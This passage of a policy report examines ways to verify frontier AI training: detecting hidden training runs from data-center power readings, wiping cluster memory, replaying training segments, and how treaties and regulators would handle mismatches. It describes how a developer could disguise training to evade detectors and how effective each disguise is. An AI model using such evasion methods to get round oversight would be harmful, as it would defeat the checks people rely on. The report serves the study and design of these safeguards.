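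Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising training, at 46 settings in all. The detector still caught at least 95 percent of windows at 43 of those settings. The only method that worked well was making the training schedule extremely irregular, and the strongest version hid 73 percent of windows.

Real training lasts much longer than five minutes, so the inspector can combine the evidence from many windows. For each one, the inspector finds p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated innocent windows that scored at least as high, and converts it into

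e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

The inspector multiplies these values together and raises the alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, and one with p = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.7. Five windows in a row with p = 0.01 would be enough to raise the alarm. Three of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run caused a false alarm.

Against the strongest disguise, this test caught 44 percent of 200 simulated training runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. Waiting longer would catch few more, because for 25 of the 200 runs the evidence did not grow on average.

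The disguise takes no extra chip time per token, but the model learns less from each one. In a small experiment, a model with 30 million weights needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same loss, or 81 percent more with better-tuned settings. If the first figure held for large models, the 5 × 10^24 unexplained operations in the accounting example would achieve only as much as about 2.6 × 10^24 operations of ordinary training. A government that badly wanted a secret model might accept that inefficiency.

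The power readings in these tests were all simulated. The training part of the simulation uses published measurements, but the researchers designed the inference part themselves and have not checked it against a real data center. Other machinery with a regular cycle could also trigger the alarm, so an alarm is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that anyone was training a model. A large energy store between the chips and the meter could smooth out the signal, unless the inspector metered the store or the chips' side of it.

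Kimpson and colleagues also assumed that the developer had declared inference. A declared training run has its own repeating cycle, which makes it hard to detect a second run alongside it. The detector searches for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so it would probably miss the ten-second steps of the invented run. The inspector could search for slower cycles by using longer frames.

### Clearing the memory

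A hidden training run has to keep its weights and optimizer state from one step to the next. If the inspector clears the cluster's memory, the run must start again or load its state from outside the cluster, and a network tap might record that traffic. For the trillion-weight model, the state is 12 TB, which the outside connection of a 100,000-chip inference cluster can carry in about five minutes.

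Cankaya describes how to check that the memory is empty. The inspector fills all the memory and disks with random data, which can't be compressed, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it under a tight deadline. A server that kept something else in memory would have to discard some of the random data. It could fetch the missing pieces from a neighboring server, but that takes one to two microseconds, compared with about a tenth of a microsecond from its own memory.

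Cankaya estimates that clearing the working memory of a group of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and clearing its built-in solid-state drives would take hours. The engineering firm Amodo Design has only begun experiments. Nobody has yet shown that a timing test over a network can distinguish one server's memory from a neighboring server's.

Daily 30-minute wipes of working memory would use about 2 percent of the cluster's time. A four-hour weekly wipe of the drives would use a little more than 2 percent. The forum post on slowing AI training suggested wiping every few minutes, which would be impossible if each wipe took 30 minutes or more.

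Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, designed related tests for single chips. In one, the inspector times how fast a chip processes data that should be in its own memory. In others, the chip solves timed puzzles, and slow answers suggest that it is busy with something else. Monfared and colleagues describe these tests as rough indicators of use, not proof.

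### How much hidden work would matter

Whether an unexplained 11 percent matters depends on the rule and the size of the cluster. For a cap on training computation, the share a developer would have to hide to reach the cap is

hidden share = cap ÷ (achievable operations per day × days)

The table gives that share for one year of hidden work, with the same chips and 45 percent utilization.

| Chips in the cluster | Cap of 10^25 operations | Cap of 10^26 operations |
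|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7% | 70% |
| 100,000 | 0.7% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 0.7% |

With 11 percent of the 100,000-chip cluster, a developer could reach 10^25 operations in 23 days and 10^26 in under eight months. Accounting that misses 11 percent is therefore too loose for either cap. Larger clusters need even more precise accounting, and the precision needed for a million chips is probably out of reach. According to the same forum post, covert reinforcement learning requires accounting for more than 95 percent of computation, a standard the example also fails.

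Regular wipes make the requirement easier to meet. If a hidden run could not carry its state past a daily wipe, it could do at most 3.9 × 10^24 operations before starting again, even on the whole 100,000-chip cluster. That is less than either cap. This may be the most useful way to combine the two checks, but it works only if the developer has no unmonitored place to save a checkpoint.

None of these methods finds chips that inspectors don't know about. Finding unregistered sites takes other means, such as satellite images, whistleblowers and tracking chips from the factory.

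## What treaties and regulators would do with replay results

A failed replay check gives an inspector evidence, but someone still has to decide whether the developer broke a rule and what should happen next. No law or international agreement in force in late 2026 appears to require replay, so most ideas about these decisions come from researchers' proposals.

### Where replay fits in the proposals

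In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of where AI chips are. Three also include re-running declared workloads: a report by Baker and colleagues, a report by Scher and Thiergart, and the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The last two come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

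Baker and colleagues give the most detailed account of how replay would work alongside other checks. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle expose a violation by itself: security features inside chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Replay belongs to the same layer as the power meters. The meters indicate how much computation took place, and replay tests whether the declared work is real. A government or a third party could run the replay on secured chips inside the developer's data center or elsewhere. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start much sooner because they need no new technology.

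Inspectors can enforce a cap on how many chips a country owns without replay, because they only have to find the chips. If a rule requires a company to run a particular safety test, inspectors can use replay to confirm that the test ran as declared, and they don't have to search for hidden work. A ban on some kinds of training is harder to enforce, because inspectors have to check the declared runs and also look for undeclared ones.

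In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that partial re-running was one to five years away, so it could be ready now or as late as 2029. The tests since then fit that range. Replay works bit for bit on models with up to 14 billion weights, but nobody has published a replay of a frontier run on a smaller cluster.

MIRI's draft treaty would have a coalition led by the United States and China cap the size of training runs. If inspectors could not establish what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. This would give developers a reason to want replay, because without a convincing check their chips would sit idle. The draft describes an end goal that countries would reach in stages.

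The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) covers several possible agreements and makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it includes cryptographic proofs of training but not re-running. The Initiative judges readiness by how sensitive the computation is. Confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that protects data during processing, already supports checks on low-sensitivity work at a limited scale. Checks on the most sensitive work would first need serious investment in data center security.

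The newest of these papers, by Shih and colleagues, came out on November 24, 2026. They discuss how to turn broad goals into checkable claims, and sort the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. Replay probably belongs with the proof-based ones. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing involving public authorities and industry.

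| Proposal | Rule to check | Inspector | Place | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Rules on the models, data and code of large AI projects | A government or a third party | Secured chips, on site or elsewhere | Replay needs substantial research, whistleblower programs much less |
| Scher and Thiergart | Cap on training computation, as a test case | Parties to the agreement | Several approaches | One to five years for partial re-running |
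| MIRI's draft treaty | Caps on training and limits on dangerous research | A coalition led by the US and China | Monitored data centers | An end goal, reached in stages |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Several possible agreements | Includes on-site inspectors | Secured data centers | Limited use now for low-sensitivity work |
| Shih and colleagues | Any shared commitment that can become a checkable claim | For the two countries to agree | For the two countries to agree | Varies by mechanism |

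### What governments ask for now

Current rules rely mostly on developers' own reports. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, and developers must notify the European Commission when a model crosses that threshold. California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that self-reporting is the only way to enforce such computation thresholds, because no technical check of training exists yet.

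The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself and ask for access to it, including its source code, and these powers could lead toward replay. But the Act doesn't oblige developers to keep every checkpoint, the data order and a log of restarts, so an inspector who wanted to re-run a segment would often find the necessary files gone. Requiring developers to keep these records would cost little compared with the training, and would keep replay possible while governments decide whether to use it.

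*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, lists four ways to check developers: audits by people, software that keeps hard-to-falsify records, hardware that reports what it did, and protection for whistleblowers. It describes recent regulation as concentrating on institutions, which mostly means audits by people.

The White House accord of September 2026, signed by President Trump and six technology companies, follows the same pattern. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force. An external auditor could use replay, but replay isn't among the reported terms.

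Talks between the United States and China are at an even earlier stage. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the planned government dialogue on AI as one of the main results of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, and warns that disputes over access and verification could damage it. Axios reported that in September the United States also announced a channel for AI incidents. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends using the dialogue to share information about emerging threats and ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, which is a much smaller step than letting a rival re-run a training segment.

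Interest in the technology itself has grown faster. In August, *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) summarized seven groups of policy ideas on automated AI research, one of which is about speeding up the development of verification. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July to support tools for pacing automated AI research. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has a commercial interest in the request. Past funding was small. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of verification devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more generally.

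### Checking inference first

Until training replay is ready, governments could agree to stop frontier training while allowing inference and checking it. The best-known plan of this kind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group wants the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research.

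*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan in which data centers for frontier training would publish their architectures, training methods and safety techniques, while those that serve customers would stay private. Publication would remove one of the greatest obstacles to replay, because a developer that has already published its methods has much less to lose when an inspector re-runs a segment of its training. The private data centers would have to show that they do only inference.

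Inference is easier to check than training because each answer depends on little data besides the model. An inspector who has the approved model can reproduce an answer from its prompt, and even a million-token prompt takes up only a few megabytes. Reproducing one training step of the hypothetical trillion-weight run requires the 12 TB state left by the previous step, which is several million times as much data. Inspectors can therefore limit how much data any declared calculation may use and rule out ordinary training without reading the developer's code. Customers would keep their AI services, so this would cost the economy less than a general shutdown.

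Supporters also argue that even temporary measures would give governments useful time. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that the necessary checks would take about a year to set up. If developers then took another year to find training methods that evade the checks, governments would have had two years to develop better verification.

Whether the pause would hold depends on how much those methods improve. Suppose an agreement limited each rack of chips to sending 10 megabytes a second, which is enough for text. Sending an update to every weight of the invented model, at one byte per weight, would take about 28 hours. If every ten-second step needed one, training would be about 10,000 times slower. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, compressed their updates 146 times and sent them only every 30 steps. With the same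 savings, a rack working on the invented model would compute for five minutes and then send for about 46, so training would take about ten times as long. Covenant-72B ran on just 20 groups of chips, and a frontier run would need far more, so the real slowdown could be much greater. Even so, a network speed limit alone looks too weak to hold back training.

Regular memory wipes would make the limit more effective, but the wiping process also needs further development. In an early test, Amodo Design reportedly took about a day to wipe one rack and left more than 100 TB uncleared. Keeping solid-state drives out of the racks might reduce the time to under an hour.

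Critics of this strategy, including Elizabeth Lui in December 2026, warn against relying on it alone. One reason is that the line between training and inference may blur. Ansari points out that models increasingly gain ability from extra computation while they answer and from later adaptation, so a rule that restricts only training may stop controlling what matters. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning already looks like inference.

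A pause would also stop training that nobody objects to, such as updates, medical models and much safety research. Verifying training runs would let some of this work continue, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect would increase the political will for an agreement. A government that paused all frontier training without a way to verify a restart would have to choose between an indefinite ban and an unverified resumption, and pressure to resume would probably grow every month.

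A third group thinks neither kind of technical check has to come first. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading laboratories, with read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. This could start quickly if governments agreed, but it would expose nearly everything developers want to protect, and inspectors would still need technical tools. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that without such tools, a person standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is calculating.

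Checking inference first seems reasonable as a stopgap because it requires much less of the technology, but governments might treat it as a substitute for research on verifying training. If governments began pilot replays with willing developers during the pause, they would have a way to end the pause.

### When a segment does not match

Inspectors would have to deal with mismatches even if every developer were honest. Suppose that temporary faults in the inspector's equipment spoil one replay in a thousand, and the inspector re-runs 300 segments. The chance of at least one mismatch is

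1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26%

Twenty such inspections a year would produce about six false alarms. The same numbers apply if the inspector re-runs 300 single steps.

One mismatch is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Suppose one developer in a hundred has falsified 1 percent of its run and the rest are honest. The inspector would find at least one mismatch for about 96 percent of the cheating developers and 26 percent of the honest ones. Because honest developers are far more numerous, only about 4 percent of the developers with a mismatch would be cheating.

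If inspectors repeated each failed replay on different machines, an honest developer would fail only if two faults hit the same segment, which at these rates happens once in a million. Only about 0.03 percent of honest developers would then fail an inspection, and roughly 97 percent of those who failed would be cheats. Ignoring the first two mismatches would work much worse, because about 36 percent of the cheats would fail no more than two checks and escape.

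Repetition only removes errors on the inspector's side. Other causes give the same mismatch every time.

| Cause | What a second replay shows | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the inspector's chips | A match with the declaration | Replace the machine and record the fault |
| Fault in the developer's chips during the original run | The same mismatch | Step hashes lead to one bad operation, usually on one chip |
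| Wrong software version | The same mismatch, often in many segments | Replay with the right version from the archive |
| Wrong metadata, such as an unlogged restart or batch size | The same mismatch | Replay with the corrected entry |
| False declaration | The same mismatch | No permitted correction reproduces the result |

With exact matching, the inspector can test a developer's explanation for a mismatch. If the developer says it logged the wrong library version, the inspector installs the version the developer names and reruns the segment. A wrong explanation has practically no chance of reproducing all 12 TB of the declared state. The inspector must also check the correction against the treaty's rules, because the missing detail might be a batch of banned data. A check with a tolerance supports an explanation much less strongly, because several explanations might bring the result close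 enough.

A fault in the developer's own cluster is the hardest case. If a chip silently made an error during training, no correct calculation can reproduce the declared state, just as if the developer had tampered with it. The size and location of the error can help distinguish the two, because a faulty chip typically spoils one operation, whereas secret training data changes gradients throughout the model. A developer might still disguise a small edit to the weights as a fault. The inspector could require the developer to keep the suspect chip for testing, or look for similar errors in other work the chip did at about the same time.

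Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses to ambiguous findings, each more severe than the last. If segment 412 of the invented run failed, an inspection could go like this:

1. The inspector repeats the replay and asks for an explanation. The developer checks its logs and may submit a correction.
2. If the mismatch remains, the inspector investigates more closely. It re-runs neighboring segments and others from the same servers, and draws a larger random sample from the rest of the run.
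3. If that doesn't settle the question, the checking programs may release more information than a yes or a no. The developer's own staff look at the disputed code or data first, and the inspector's staff do so only as a last resort.
4. If the suspected violation is dangerous and may still be going on, the inspector demands that some or all of the developer's clusters switch off during the investigation.
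5. If the evidence remains inconclusive, the other parties may impose part of a penalty, so that a developer can't gain from a long series of doubtful cases.

Closer investigation takes up the developer's time, which gives the developer a reason to keep careful records. Similarly, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't resolve a discrepancy, it may have a facility count its nuclear material again, which is slow and expensive. The closest equivalent for AI would be to replay a long, continuous stretch of the run. Replaying ten neighboring segments of the invented run would take an inspector with 1,000 chips nearly 12 days.

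The treaty should set a deadline for each response. Otherwise a developer could go on submitting corrections until it had released the model.

### Who decides

One group should decide whether a replay failed, and another whether the developer violated the treaty. Engineers can answer the first question, especially if both sides use exact arithmetic and a referee can recompute the disputed operation. The second also depends on intent, on how serious the breach is and on what governments are willing to do about it. The IAEA divides the work similarly, verifying compliance and reporting apparent violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council.

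A domestic regulator has the simpler task because it can order a company to hand over records, fine it and defend the decision in court, while two rival states have no court above them. Baker and colleagues cite studies of arms control that recommend a permanent commission of experts, where each side can raise doubts and explain anomalies before they lead to accusations. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* includes consultation and review after an incident, with technical officials and industry representatives in its working groups. This design is for AI incidents in general, but a commission on replay results would need much the same people.

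A third-party inspector might have less reason to steal secrets or damage equipment, but it would take longer to set up and would lack a large state's intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

The rule for approving an inspection matters as much as the choice of inspector. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, an on-site inspection needs the support of at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's council votes to stop it within 12 hours. Routine replays should need no vote. For other replays, the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule is better, because checkpoints are easy to delete and council members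 friendly to the developer could delay a vote.

### Three inspections or seven

The negotiations over nuclear testing in the early 1960s show how a disagreement over follow-up inspections can limit a treaty. Seismographs could detect many underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it had reduced its demand to seven visits a year. The Soviet Union, which regarded such visits as cover for spying, offered no more than three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from outside the other's territory. Both kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

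Negotiators would probably argue less over routine replays than over mismatches the machines couldn't explain, because a machine can re-run hundreds of steps without any inspector seeing the developer's files. If honest errors produced six unexplained mismatches a year and the treaty allowed only three closer investigations, the quota would be gone by the middle of the year. A cheat could also use up the quota by deliberately causing harmless mismatches. Researchers can make the negotiation easier by measuring beforehand how often honest replays fail and removing the causes.

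The 1963 test-ban treaty also resembles the proposal to check inference first, because both build an agreement around what is easy to verify. But the treaty still allowed underground tests, which were hard to check. An agreement that allowed only inference would ban training, which is also hard to check, and its success would depend on showing that the permitted work leaves no room for it.

Soviet fears of spying reflect a more general problem in arms control. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that many agreements fail because an inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating would also reveal information that helps the other side militarily. A similar argument in the defense magazine *War on the Rocks* is that better assurance can require giving up more secrecy.

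Replay reduces how much confidential information an inspection reveals but doesn't eliminate the disclosure. A single "fail" for a sample of 300 segments reveals about one bit. Identifying the segment reveals about 8 more, the step within it about 7, and the operation about 20 if the step has a million operations. By then an inspector has learned fewer than 40 bits, though even those could answer some questions about the model's design. If the disputed operation is too sensitive for a referee to see, or if the code itself is suspect, the next stage may involve showing people kilobytes of code or data, which is enough to describe a valuable training method.

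An inspector could abuse this sequence by faking a mismatch to get a closer look. The treaty could guard against this by allowing a closer investigation only when a third party's cluster finds the same mismatch. AI auditors might also help one day, because the facility could erase their memory after an investigation, which it can't do with human inspectors. Baker and colleagues consider it unclear when such systems will be reliable enough.

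### Intrusion and power

Verification on this scale also worries people with nothing to hide from a rival government. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including search warrants and reviews of training code, and accepts that some may prove undesirable. Replay is less intrusive than most of these, but it requires developers to keep data they might otherwise delete. If a model was trained on real conversations, that data would include what people said in them.

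Baker and colleagues suggest several safeguards for such data. Large customers could keep their own logs and supply them only when an inspector asks. Developers could delete data after a few days if a check found nothing wrong. But deleting data this soon conflicts with keeping records for years so that better methods can expose old violations. A treaty could require hashes and checkpoints to be kept for longer than the conversations. Inspectors could then no longer replay the affected steps, because a checkpoint is of little use without the batch.

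To protect small developers, Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. This keeps inspectors away from universities, startups and home computers, at least at first. But the computation needed to train a model with a given ability falls over time, so governments would come under pressure to lower the threshold. Inspectors would then have to check more and more people for the same level of safety.

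The most serious objection is that whoever controls verification may gain power over everyone else's AI. An authority that approves training recipes could favor certain companies, and a government could use a safety treaty to monitor critics at home. MIRI concedes that its draft treaty creates some openings for authoritarian rule, but thinks the present course is riskier. Four of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include kill switches, which would let an authority disable chips remotely.

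Replay is less open to this kind of abuse because it cannot stop a chip from working. An inspector who finds a mismatch still has to persuade someone else to act, and the developer can respond with a result that others can reproduce. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action and that governments be careful with tools that combine checking and enforcement. These rules would protect a state from its rivals better than they would protect a company from its own government, which can already order a data center to close. Protection for companies would have to come from courts, published rules and a narrow legal definition of what an inspector may look for.
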